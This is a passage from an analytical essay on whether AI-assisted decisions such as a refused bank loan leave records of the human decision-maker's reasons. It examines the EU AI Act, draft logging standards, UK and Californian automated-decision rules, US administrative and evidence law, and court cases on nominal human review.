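Article 86 comes closest to requiring reasons. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person considers the effect on their health, safety or fundamental rights adverse, they can obtain an explanation from the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 86* specifies that the explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

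The bank could describe the role of the system from its own procedures, but "the main elements of the decision" are harder to describe. Mahale reads this phrase as referring to the substance of the human decision, not to how the model produced its output. If that is right, the bank needs to know what the officer decided and why, and the three factors on her screen are an adequate answer only if she relied on them.

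Article 86 does not define "main elements", which could also mean just the refusal, the amount and the 12% limit, all of which the bank has on file. A bank with no record of the officer's reasons will naturally prefer this narrower reading. On either reading, the applicant has a right to an explanation, but the article does not require the bank to record the reasons when the decision is made. The bank could ask the officer nine months later and pass on whatever she said.

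It is also uncertain whether anyone can use the right to an explanation yet. Mahale argues that Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the amending regulation postponed only three sections of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On this view, the right will have applied for sixteen months before anyone must keep the logs that could support an explanation.

The amended Article 113 supports Mahale on the date, but under Article 111 the Act as a whole applies to operators of existing high-risk systems only if those systems change significantly after the start date for Chapter III. Read literally, that exempts the operator of any Annex III system in use today, since all of them predate December 2027. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are also postponed. A court might still enforce the right in Article 86 because the legislature chose not to delay it. Until one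 does, the applicant could cite Article 86 in his complaint, but the bank would have a serious counterargument.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and he may have a better claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR gives people some rights to information about automated decisions, and the EU's highest court has held that a credit score can count as such a decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

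### Standards that refer back to the law

The Act leaves many details to *harmonised standards*, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. If the Act does not say what a log for a credit model must contain, a standard might.

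Mahale found that the law leaves the content of the logs to a standard, while the Commission's request for that standard refers back to the law. Article 12 sets the three purposes of the logs and, outside biometric identification, does not specify their content. The Commission's current standardisation request, from June 2025, describes what the record-keeping standard should contain in 32 words. The standard must set out specifications for record-keeping, which "shall comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 12".

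The circularity is less serious than it first appears, because the committee that writes the standard can supply the content itself. As Mahale acknowledges, the same wording recurs throughout the request, and engineers would not normally look in such a request for a list of fields. Mahale is also concerned with a different gap, which is that it is hard to find out which step in a chain of AI components caused an outcome.

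The argument is stronger for the officer's reasons. Article 12 never mentions a person's reasons, so a committee could cover every element of it without needing to include them. Adding a field for reasons would go beyond what the Commission asked for.

AESIA's guide, as revised in December 2025, still referred to a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. The drafters have since split it into three parts. Part 1, the *AI trustworthiness framework* from CEN (the European Committee for Standardization), covers logging. Part 2, CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers transparency. Part 3, on human oversight, appears in the German institute's edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Part 1 cites a separate international draft on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, as a source of requirements.

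| Draft | Subject | Latest stage | Closest it comes to a person's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public enquiry until 20 August 2026; planned publication 30 May 2027 | A clause on the people involved in reviewing biometric matches |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Public enquiry until 7 October 2026 | Clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs, and on documenting biometric reviews |
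| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | Final draft in 2026 | A log entry when a user or operator intervenes |

Anyone can buy the first draft, and its opening pages are free to read, although Mahale treats its content as unknown because drafts at the enquiry stage are not public documents. Those pages define *traceability*, in the context of Article 12, as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for a regulator or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The bank could fully meet this test for the refused loan without recording how the officer interpreted the 14%. It would only need to show that the right version of the model produced the figure and that the bank used the model to assess a loan.

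The draft defines an *event* as any change of state or circumstances, such as changes in sensor readings, accuracy, security status or data quality. The click at 10:06 would count, because it changed the application from pending to refused. The officer's failure to open the payslip might also count, since the definition covers an expected change that does not happen. But her belief that the overtime might end changes nothing in the software unless she has a place to enter it.

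Neither the draft's stated purposes for logging nor its clause headings mention a person's rationale. The detailed requirements in its clause on events that help deployers monitor the system could conceivably include an operator's comment. The draft also usefully requires that, if a possible harm is irreversible, logs be kept until people can identify the harm and attribute it. For some systems, that would be a considerable improvement on six months.

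ISO/IEC 24970 is further along. National bodies voted on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. The final draft that followed is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the project page for the German edition, lists the international text with the year 2026 in its number and the European version as still a final draft.

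VDE, a German engineering association, summarised the earlier draft in *EU AI Act* (2025). Routine operation, automated checks, and interventions by users or operators would each trigger logging. If the officer had overridden the recommendation, the log would therefore have recorded the override. According to VDE, the information to log includes error codes, severity, recovery attempts, times, component names and, where privacy permits, user names. The list does not include a person's reasons for intervening. It is also unclear whether agreeing with a recommendation would count as an intervention.

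VDE also reports that the draft does not impose a fixed schema and that an annex offers a sample data structure for organisations to adapt. If published, ISO/IEC 24970 would be an international standard for AI logs, but it would not give two banks a common field for recording reasons, because each could adapt the sample differently and still comply. EU law has prescribed such fields elsewhere, as in the statement of reasons that online platforms must give under the Digital Services Act.

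The draft on human oversight is the most likely place for a field for the officer's reasoning. Its contents list includes separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, clauses on awareness of automation bias and testing for it, and a category for retrospective review. But the only clause headed "documentation requirements" within the oversight rules is for biometric identification. The general documentation clauses concern the instructions for use and the technical documentation, which the provider writes before the officer sees a file. An override clause could still require the software to prompt for a reason, but the requirement would probably cover only departures from the recommendation and not agreement with it, which is the harder case.

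ISO and IEC also have a project on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. It is guidance, so it is more likely to advise organisations on arranging oversight than to specify the fields of a record.

### When a person's involvement removes the safeguards

British and Californian law give people safeguards against decisions in which no person took a real part. Whether these safeguards apply depends on *meaningful human involvement*, the legal idea that a person really participated in a decision and did not merely approve a machine's output.

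In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the old rule on automated decisions with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by *profiling*, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, as in credit scoring. Article 22D lets the government make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

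Under Article 22C, if a significant decision rests solely on automated processing, the organisation must give the person information about it and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A refused loan would normally count as significant. If a loan officer was meaningfully involved, Article 22C requires none of these safeguards, although the applicant keeps their general data protection rights, including access to their data.

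Suppose the refused applicant lives in the UK and any of the four officers imagined earlier might have handled his file. The officer who worked through the payslip and would have refused anyway was meaningfully involved, so Article 22C would give the applicant no rights. The officer who clicked while on the phone was not meaningfully involved, so the applicant could demand that a person look at his case. It is debatable whether the two officers who deferred, one to the model and one to her manager, were meaningfully involved. All four left the same record, so neither the applicant nor the bank can tell from it which rights he has.

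The new articles do not require the officer to write down her reasons. But the bank must be able to demonstrate that it complies with data protection law, and it will struggle to show meaningful involvement if its only record is a click and a user name. The Home Office is in a similar position. It says that staff consider every recommendation from its immigration tool, and whether the decisions count as automated depends partly on that claim.

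The ICO warns in its guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the new articles, that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. It also treats analysing how often reviewers accept or reject outputs, and why, as part of monitoring that risk. An organisation could count acceptances from its logs, but it cannot analyse why people accepted recommendations unless they recorded their reasons. Together with the ICO's advice on explaining how and why a person reached a judgement, this makes a good case for recording reasons, but it is only guidance and does not set out a form for them.

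California's rules are more precise about what the person must do. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and healthcare. Technology substantially replaces a person when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses that already use the technology for such decisions must comply by 1 January 2027.

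Lending is also on the list of significant decisions, but most of the data in a bank's loan files falls under a federal financial privacy law instead of the Californian statute, so hiring is a more useful test. The recruiter in TechTarget's example, who saw only a summary of the interview, may meet the first and third conditions if she understood that summary and had full authority to choose. She meets the second only if she also looked at other relevant information, such as the interview recording or the candidate's application.

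If she fails the test, the employer is using automated decision-making technology. It must notify candidates beforehand, let them opt out unless an exception applies, and explain on request how the technology works and how the employer used its output in their case. One exception lets the employer offer an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision, instead of an opt-out. If she passes, the technology falls outside the definition and none of these duties applies, so a candidate whose application she read carefully has no right to an explanation under these rules.

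Article 86 of the EU Act covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of a system's output, whether or not a person was involved. A loan applicant would therefore still be owed an explanation even if a loan officer had carefully reviewed the output. In this respect, Article 86 is much better suited than the British and Californian rules to recommendations that a person confirms.

The Californian conditions at least make clear what a business has to prove. Training records could show that the recruiter knew how to use the output, and a written policy could show that she had the authority to depart from it. A log showing that she played the recording would help prove that she reviewed it. A note such as "the summary leaves out her two years as a team leader" would be stronger evidence, because she could not have got that from the summary. The regulations do not require such notes, but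 an employer has a strong motive to collect them, since a few words in a text box could exempt it from providing the notice, the opt-out and the explanation. A candidate might therefore wonder whether the recruiter wrote a note to record her thinking or because the form required one.

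## What courts and regulators need from a record of reasons

Long before employers had text boxes for recording reasons, judges had to decide how to treat reasons that officials were required to write, and whether officials could supply better ones later. Most of the resulting rules govern public bodies and only some apply to a private bank, but together they show what a record of reasons must contain to be useful in a dispute.

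### Grounds given at the time

American courts judge a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it decided. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers benefit from shares they bought during its reorganisation, relying on principles that courts had developed for people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court held that those principles did not support the order, and it would not uphold the order on other grounds that the Commission raised only in court. The Commission then reconsidered the case, reached the same result based on its experience and the statute it administered, and won in 1947.

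The grounds can be very brief. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Camp v. Pitts* (1973) arose after the Comptroller of the Currency, who charters national banks, refused to let a group open one in Hartsville, South Carolina. He first wrote only that the factors in support of a new bank were "not favorable". After a second inspection, he wrote that he could not reach a favourable conclusion on need, and listed the deposits of five institutions already serving the area. An appeals court found this explanation too unclear to review and ordered a trial with new evidence from both sides.

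The Supreme Court set that order aside. The agency's explanation "may have been curt", but it gave the deciding reason, that the area did not need another bank. The lower court had to judge the decision on that finding. If it needed more, it could ask the agency for affidavits or testimony explaining the reason further.

By this standard, a loan officer at a public lender would not need to write much. If the officer wrote "A third of the pay is overtime", a court could check that against the payslip. "Agree with score" would also give a reason, but the lender would then have to defend the model.

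In the most important recent case, an official followed a recommendation from another person. In September 2017 the US Attorney General advised Elaine Duke, the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security, to end DACA, a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the country as children. Duke ended it the next day in a memo that cited his letter and court rulings on a related programme. After a district court found her explanation inadequate, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a second memo with additional policy reasons. It came nine months after the decision, the same delay as in the loan case.

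Chief Justice Roberts wrote in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) that an agency whose original grounds prove inadequate has two options. It can explain more fully what it was thinking at the time, without adding new reasons, or it can make a new decision, which can rest on new reasons but must follow the procedure for new decisions. Secretary Nielsen had "declined to disturb" Acting Secretary Duke's decision to end DACA rather than making a new one, so the Court disregarded the policy reasons that Duke had never given. A public lender in the same position could ask its officer to expand on "income too thin" but could not replace that reason with the missed card payment.

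Duke had to accept the Attorney General's view that DACA was unlawful, but the Court held that it was still up to her department to decide what to do about it. Her memo was deficient because she had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the associated benefits, or how much people had come to depend on the programme. Similarly, an official who accepts a risk estimate of 14% still has to choose between refusing the loan, lending less and asking for a guarantor. A record showing only that she agreed with the estimate would leave out that choice.

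According to the Federalist Society, an American legal association, Justice Kavanaugh thought the Court should have focused on the second memo, Nielsen's, which he thought reasonably explained the decision. His view has some merit, since an agency may gain little from having to decide again if it can do so for the same reasons. But a new decision at least gives a refused applicant a fresh look at the case, which a later defence of the old decision does not.

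### Asking officials what they were thinking

American courts usually refuse to let litigants question an official about the reasons for a decision, even when the written grounds look thin. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Secretary of Agriculture had set the rates that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge. A trial court let the agents' lawyers question him about how closely he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. The Supreme Court held that the trial court should not have allowed those questions, just as nobody may cross-examine a judge about how he reached a judgment.

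An earlier ruling in the same dispute held that the person who decides must actually consider the evidence, but the law seldom lets anyone ask officials whether they did. The written record therefore matters much more. If an official stops someone's benefits on an AI system's recommendation, that person may never get to ask whether the official read the file.

Officials have less protection from being questioned about their reasons when they wrote nothing down. In *Overton Park, Inc. v. Volpe* (1971), the Secretary of Transportation had approved a motorway through a Memphis park without formal findings. The U.S. Supreme Court would not rely on affidavits the government prepared for the lawsuit, and ordered a review of everything that was before the Secretary when he decided. If that record did not show which factors he had considered, the trial court could require an explanation. The Court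 recognised that without findings from the time, questioning the officials might be the only way to review the decision effectively. When such findings exist, a challenger must make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before questioning officials, so an agency that records its reasons promptly protects its staff from having to testify.

Hurst, writing in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, describes the rule that courts may consider only the agency's record, which includes all materials before the decision-maker at the time. When a decision is AI-assisted, it can be unclear which materials those are. If an official's screen showed a score and three factors, with a payslip one click away, the agency could argue that the payslip was before her whether or not she opened it. An interaction log would show whether she did, but the record rule does not require an agency to create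 one.

A record made promptly can also be false. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Secretary's claim that he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights law. The evidence of how he had reached the decision did not match that reason. Some of the evidence came from outside the agency's original record, and challengers rarely obtain such evidence.

### The EU duty to state reasons

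Under Article 296 of one of the EU's founding treaties, the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the institutions must give reasons for their legal acts, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes giving reasons part of the right to good administration. The EU Court of Justice has long held that the statement must show the institution's reasoning clearly enough for the person affected to understand the decision and for the Court to review it, but need not address every fact and argument. The person should normally receive the reasons with the decision, and an institution that gave none cannot correct the omission by giving them for the first time in court. National authorities have similar duties when they carry out EU law.

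*Evolving AI-based automation* (Galetta and Hofmann, 2023) argues that the requirements of legality and accountability continue to apply as EU and national administrations adopt AI. An official who adopts a recommendation must therefore justify the decision as she would any other. But the reasons are the institution's, so a colleague in the legal department can draft them, and the Court will mainly examine whether they are clear and correct rather than whether the official had them in mind. The duty to give reasons helps the person affected get a justification, but it does much less to show that somebody thought about the case. Górski's standard for credit decisions has the same weakness.

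### What an English official should have found out

English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, although fairness or a statute often requires them. Once an authority has given reasons, courts are wary of letting it replace them. In *ex parte Ermakov*, a homelessness case from the 1990s, a council gave one reason in its decision letter, and a housing officer later gave a different one in an affidavit. The Court of Appeal held that later evidence may clarify the original reasons or, in exceptional cases, correct an error in them, but may not fundamentally change them.

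English courts also ask whether the decision-maker knew enough to decide. This duty to inquire comes from a 1970s dispute over schools in Tameside. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, and had to choose the pupils before term began. The Secretary of State doubted that it could do so in time because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and he ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan for comprehensive schools. In the House of Lords, Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information to answer it. The minister had not, because he never established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers.

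Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that when an AI recommendation materially influences an official's decision, the duty of reasonable inquiry should cover the suitability and reliability of the AI system as well as the facts of the case. How much inquiry is enough would depend on the statute and on the nature and degree of the official's reliance. The argument matters most for decisions in which a person is meaningfully involved, because the safeguards for automated decisions in Article 22C of the UK GDPR do not apply to them. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) observe in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* that many government systems are only partly automated, so such decisions are common.

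The duty to inquire is not currently demanding. In a 2014 case brought by the Plantagenet Alliance about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court explained that the authority itself decides what to ask and how far to go. The law does not require every inquiry that would have been sensible. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. This is a version of the *Wednesbury* standard, the traditional English test for irrational decisions. The missing information must be so important that the decision is irrational without it. The Court of Appeal added in *Balajigari* (2019) that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

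According to Huq, Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is enough. Craig would expect officials to inquire further when AI plays a large part in their decisions. Alternatively, he suggests that courts review decisions more closely where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard is sufficient. If an authority relies heavily on a recommendation, information about the system's reliability may become central to a rational decision, and courts can then expect further inquiry without a new test.

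The choice between them affects how much an authority would have to put on file. Suppose the Home Office had tested its immigration tool once, on a few hundred old cases, with good results. Under the existing standard, a judge might well accept that a reasonable department could stop there. Under closer review, the department would have to defend the size of the test and explain why it had not checked particular nationalities or kinds of case. Huq's approach is easier for a judge to adopt, but its effect depends on whether courts will call information about an AI system central. There is some sign that the duty can tighten in this way. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent case suggesting that the Home Secretary has a heavier duty of inquiry in some detention decisions than lawyers had thought.

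A caseworker cannot be expected to validate a machine-learning system, so most of what Huq's argument requires would be kept in a central file of tests and known weaknesses. *AI in local decision making*, by Browne Jacobson, a law firm that advises councils, similarly warns about an authority that cannot explain the provenance, relevance or quality of its key inputs. Still, neither a central file nor an "accept" click shows how much a caseworker relied on the tool in a particular case, and in Huq's argument the degree of reliance helps determine how much inquiry is enough.

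A department may not know how its staff rely on a tool in general either. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines the duty to inquire as a possible basis for challenging public bodies that fail to collect systemic information. If that approach succeeded, a claimant could argue that a department had acted irrationally by recording why staff reject recommendations but never why they accept them. This argument would be ambitious under the present standard. In *Information Law and Automated Governance* (2023), Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, was more hopeful about automated processes, which engineers can program to leave a good audit trail for later review. Such a trail would not cover the official's own reasoning.

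### When a bank owes reasons

None of these duties applies to the private bank in the loan case. It can refuse a loan for any reason the law does not prohibit, and it must explain its decision only where a particular law requires it to, as some consumer credit laws do.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which national laws were due to apply from 20 November 2026, covers loans of this size. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view, and have the lender review the assessment and the decision. The word "involves" is broad and does not exclude a case in which an officer clicked to confirm. But the explanation concerns the assessment, including the logic of the automated processing and its effect on the decision, so a bank could largely comply without knowing what the officer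 thought.

American law is more explicit about her reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell him that he can request them. The official commentary covers lenders that combine a score with human judgement:

- If the score alone leads to refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in the score.
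- If the applicant passes the scoring stage and a person then refuses him, the reasons must come from what that person reviewed.
- If the score puts the application in a grey band and a person then refuses it, the reasons must come from both.

An American bank that refers every applicant between 12% and 15% to an officer would therefore need her reasons as well as the three factors on her screen. This is a much clearer requirement than any in the EU's AI Act. The commentary also says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. It does not specify how the officer's reasons should reach the person or program that writes the letter, and a bank that recorded only her click would have to guess her reasons or ask her for them.

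Regulators can punish lenders that explain too little. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company about 492,000 euros for not adequately explaining automated credit card refusals to customers who asked about them.

If the applicant sued, *Chenery* would not confine the private bank to its original grounds, as it would a public agency, so the bank could call the officer to explain what she was thinking nine months earlier. But *Morgan* would not protect her from questioning, and the applicant's lawyer could ask how long she looked at the payslip and how many recommendations she had confirmed that day. A note from 10:05 would help or hurt her depending on whether it matched her testimony. In discrimination cases, American courts often treat a company's shifting explanations as a sign that the stated reason is a pretext.

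### Getting the file into evidence

A record must be admitted before it can be used in court. Under the American federal rules, whoever offers a document has to show that it is what they claim it is. The law firm Baker Botts notes that Rule 901 sets a low bar, requiring only enough evidence to support such a finding. For a log, the bank could use the method in Rule 901(b)(9), which is to describe the system and show that it produces accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses abolishing that provision and reports a warning from the rulemakers' own adviser that this could have unintended consequences for "simple machine-generated evidence", a category that includes the log with the times 10:02 and 10:06.

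Another problem is that the officer's note is *hearsay*, a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. If the applicant uses the note against the bank, courts generally admit it as the bank's own statement. If the bank wants to rely on it, it usually has to use the exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time. The bank must have kept the record in the course of its regular activity and must make such records as a regular practice. The judge can still exclude the note if the other side shows that its source or the circumstances make it untrustworthy.

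A note that every officer writes before confirming would probably qualify, but a memo that the complaints department wrote nine months later probably would not. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway offered a statement that a train driver had given two days after a fatal crossing accident. The Supreme Court excluded it, even though the railway took such statements routinely, because their main use was in litigation, not in running trains. A bank that introduced a reason box purely on its lawyers' advice might face the same objection, so it would do well to use the notes for training or quality checks too.

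Another exception covers statements about a person's state of mind at the time, including motive. It generally excludes statements of memory offered to prove the fact remembered. "I am refusing because the overtime may stop" could be admitted under this exception if the officer wrote it at 10:05, but "I refused because I thought the overtime might stop", written nine months later, could not. The exception follows the distinction between a contemporaneous record and a reconstruction quite closely.

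The machine's part of the file follows different rules, which are unsettled. American judges have spent three years considering whether AI output needs its own rule of evidence. When an expert witness relies on AI, the court can test its reliability under the rule on expert evidence, but that rule does not clearly apply when the witness only ran the system and doesn't know how it works (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The committee's proposed Rule 707 would hold AI output offered without an expert to the same reliability standard.

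The proposal has stalled. In May 2026 the committee declined to recommend it for now and worked on a redraft that would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. The redraft would also require notice to the other side. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee above it took no action in June and sent the rule back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts the earliest possible effective date more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

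The delay may matter little in a dispute about the officer's reasons. The redraft would require the bank to show that the model was reliable if the bank offered the 14% figure to prove that the applicant was a bad risk. If the bank offered the figure only to show what was on the officer's screen, its accuracy would be a separate question. The redraft does not cover how to record a person's response to an AI recommendation.

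Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, prefers to treat AI statements as hearsay. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit, whereas his account of what another person told him would normally be hearsay. Furman's committee considers the hearsay rule a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin answers that the hearsay framework also separates statements courts should admit from those they should exclude. Under his approach, both the 14% and the officer's note would have to be assessed under that framework, but the officer could at least answer questions in court about her part.

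### Human reviews that failed to convince

Courts have begun to examine companies' claims that a person reviewed a machine's proposal. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers in the UK and Portugal whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said in its defence that software flagged suspicious activity, a specialist team investigated, and two employees had to agree before the company deactivated an account. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

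The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that its employees played more than a symbolic part in deactivating drivers, and had not explained those employees' qualifications or level of knowledge. The drivers had also had no chance to give their side beforehand. The court therefore treated the deactivations as automated decisions, which entitled the drivers to information about the logic behind them. In a parallel judgment about Ola, another ride-hailing company, it took the same view of automatic deductions from drivers' pay, because Ola had not shown meaningful human intervention.

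Agreement between two people is a stronger safeguard than one officer's click, but it did not help Uber. The company had evidence of how it generally handled such cases, but too little evidence of what its employees did in these cases. A short note from each employee on the trips they had examined and the innocent explanations they had ruled out might have changed the result, although there still would have been no contact with the drivers.

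In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, which argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every instance, and the formal presence of a decision-maker at the bank did not outweigh that finding.

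The Court did not examine any bank's file, so the judgment gives no test for when a lender draws strongly on a score. A lender could try to show that it doesn't draw strongly on scores by producing its override rate, or notes in which officers gave independent grounds. In the loan case, a note about overtime would help the lender, while "agree with score" would be evidence against it. In February 2025, the Court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet Austria over a refused mobile phone contract. That ruling strengthened the right to an explanation of how an automated process used someone's data, but it did not deal with a reviewer's reasons.

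In American lawsuits against health insurers, patients have argued that their contracts required a clinician to make the decision. In March 2025 a federal court in California let part of a case against Cigna proceed. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds per claim signing off on batches of denials that an algorithm had selected, although the plaintiffs' health plans reserved decisions on medical necessity for a medical director. A month earlier, a court in Minnesota had allowed similar contract claims against UnitedHealth because the insurer's documents told patients that clinical staff and physicians made coverage decisions. Both courts were ruling on allegations and had not yet weighed any records of review. If the Cigna figure is right, timestamps alone may be enough to discredit the review.

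### What one record would have to satisfy

These bodies of law overlap enough that a single record could serve several of them. It would need to have:

- a ground specific enough for someone to check against the facts
- evidence of when the decision-maker gave it
- the material available at that moment, and preferably what she opened
- the identity of whoever decided, and their authority to decide otherwise

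Courts and regulators also disagree about whose reasons count, which is the harder problem for a common format. An EU institution gives its own reasons, which several people may have drafted. Regulation B requires a lender to give the principal reasons for a refusal, including the officer's if the case reached her. The Uber judgment depended on what particular employees did and whether they were competent to do it. A single field marked "reason" would mix an institution's justification with an individual's account of her thinking, so a standard would need to record them separately and show who wrote each.

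Later additions would also need fields separate from the original note. Under *Chenery* and *Ermakov*, a court must be able to distinguish an elaboration from a new ground. A private bank may offer either, and the judge decides whether to believe it. A format that let staff overwrite the original note would be useless for the public bodies and risky for the bank.

English law may also require the record to link to what the organisation knew about the AI system, if courts accept Huq's argument. Regulation B has no such requirement, and its short list of reasons for the applicant would be a poor place for test results. Banks might also resist a shared format because the applicant's lawyer could obtain whatever the officer wrote. An officer who knows this may write only a few safe words, so a format that suits lawyers could capture very little of what she thought.

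## How to test whether a record can answer a legal question

Researchers have proposed tests that an organisation can apply to a finished record, or even a blank form, before any lawsuit. If the bank waited for a lawsuit to find out whether its form for officers' reasons was any good, thousands of loan files might already share the same fault.

### What to keep at each stage

*Reviewability* is the broadest of these proposals. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) call a process reviewable if the organisation keeps enough information about its people and technology for others to examine both individual decisions and the whole process. They took the idea from English administrative law, in which judges mostly ask whether an authority made a decision properly, not whether the decision was right. Their approach also covers decisions that a person makes with the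 help of a model's output.

They divide the process into four stages. Commissioning covers defining the problem, assessing the likely impact and buying the system. Model building runs from collecting data to testing. Decision-making includes deploying the system, using it in individual cases and dealing with the consequences. Investigation consists of audits and disclosures. At each stage, the organisation works out who may have to answer to whom, and keeps information that is accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to that audience. Recording everything creates privacy risks and can make the useful parts hard to find. Incomplete records can also mislead by suggesting a problem arose somewhere it did not.

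The refused loan belongs to the step of using the system. At that step, the bank would normally keep the model's inputs and output, what the officer's screen showed her, and information about her part in the decision. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice tends to depart from written procedures. A policy that officers review every file would therefore not be enough. But Cobbe and colleagues deliberately prescribe no design and leave record formats to later guidance. One bank could record that the officer opened the payslip, another could ask her for a written reason, and both could call their process reviewable.

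### When a record can answer a question

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026), a technical report from July, offers a narrower test for one yes-or-no question at a time. A record can answer the question only if every case that would produce the same record has the same true answer.

Janssen argues that for findings about specific events, a record needs *legal typing* and a relation. Legal typing labels each event with its legally relevant category, for example that a message contained protected data. The relation is the connection between events that the answer depends on, such as that one piece of information came from another, or that a permission was still valid when someone used it.

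Janssen gives the example of two AI agents in one firm. The firm lets one agent read confidential files about a deal and the other send messages to its traders. The log shows a read and a send. Whether anyone breached the barrier between the deal team and the traders depends on whether information from the files reached the trading desk, which the log does not show.

Janssen also asks, "Was a human able to intervene?" Suppose a bank's fraud software flags an account at 14:00:00, alerts a supervisor, and freezes the account at 14:00:30. The log contains the alert, the freeze and the software's permission to act. The supervisor may have had the right to cancel the freeze and a working button to do so, or her access may have expired at noon. The log is the same either way, so it cannot show whether she was able to intervene.

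According to Janssen, the answer depends on whether a person had the authority to intervene and a usable window in which to do so. The bank would therefore have to record the supervisor's authority at 14:00 and the time between her receiving the alert and the last moment she could cancel. Janssen limits the criterion to findings of fact and excludes evaluative matters such as fairness, but "usable" is partly evaluative. The record can show that she had thirty seconds, and a court or regulator would still have to decide whether that was long enough.

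The same question is easier to answer about the refused loan. The bank needs an entry showing that the officer's role on that date let her lend up to 15%, and it has to link that entry to this application. Its log already shows that the refusal waited for her click. If nobody limited her time per file, she could take as long as she liked. This record would help show that oversight was possible, which a bare log may fail to do even if it satisfies the EU AI Act's logging rule. But the record would be the same for all four officers imagined earlier, including the one on the phone, since each could have intervened.

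"Did she refuse because of the overtime?" is much harder to answer. The bank could add a field for reasons and link it to the refusal, so that the record had both the typing and the relation. But she might type "overtime" after deferring to the score, and the record would then have the same content even though the correct answer was the opposite. Read literally, Janssen's definition implies that nothing she writes could settle the question. Janssen addresses this by treating honesty separately. A record that meets the criterion is legible, but it may still be incomplete, wrongly labelled or written in bad faith. The criterion is best understood as a test of what a record would settle if all its entries were true.

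Read that way, the criterion comes close to a truism, because nobody can find a fact in a record that lacks it. Janssen acknowledges this risk and has designed an experiment to test for it. Three panels of practitioners in fields such as data protection and audit would answer the same questions about the same cases. The first panel would get a bare action log, the second the log and a graph of how information flowed, and the third a record with both relations and legal labels. Panellists could answer yes, no or "cannot determine". If the panel with bare logs did as well on relational questions as the panel with full records, the criterion would be false or trivial.

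Janssen's report contains no results, and recruitment had not begun. Even if experts did clearly better with the full records, that would show only that they can find facts someone has written down for them. It would not show whether a bank could collect those facts for every loan.

### Ten questions for a decision record

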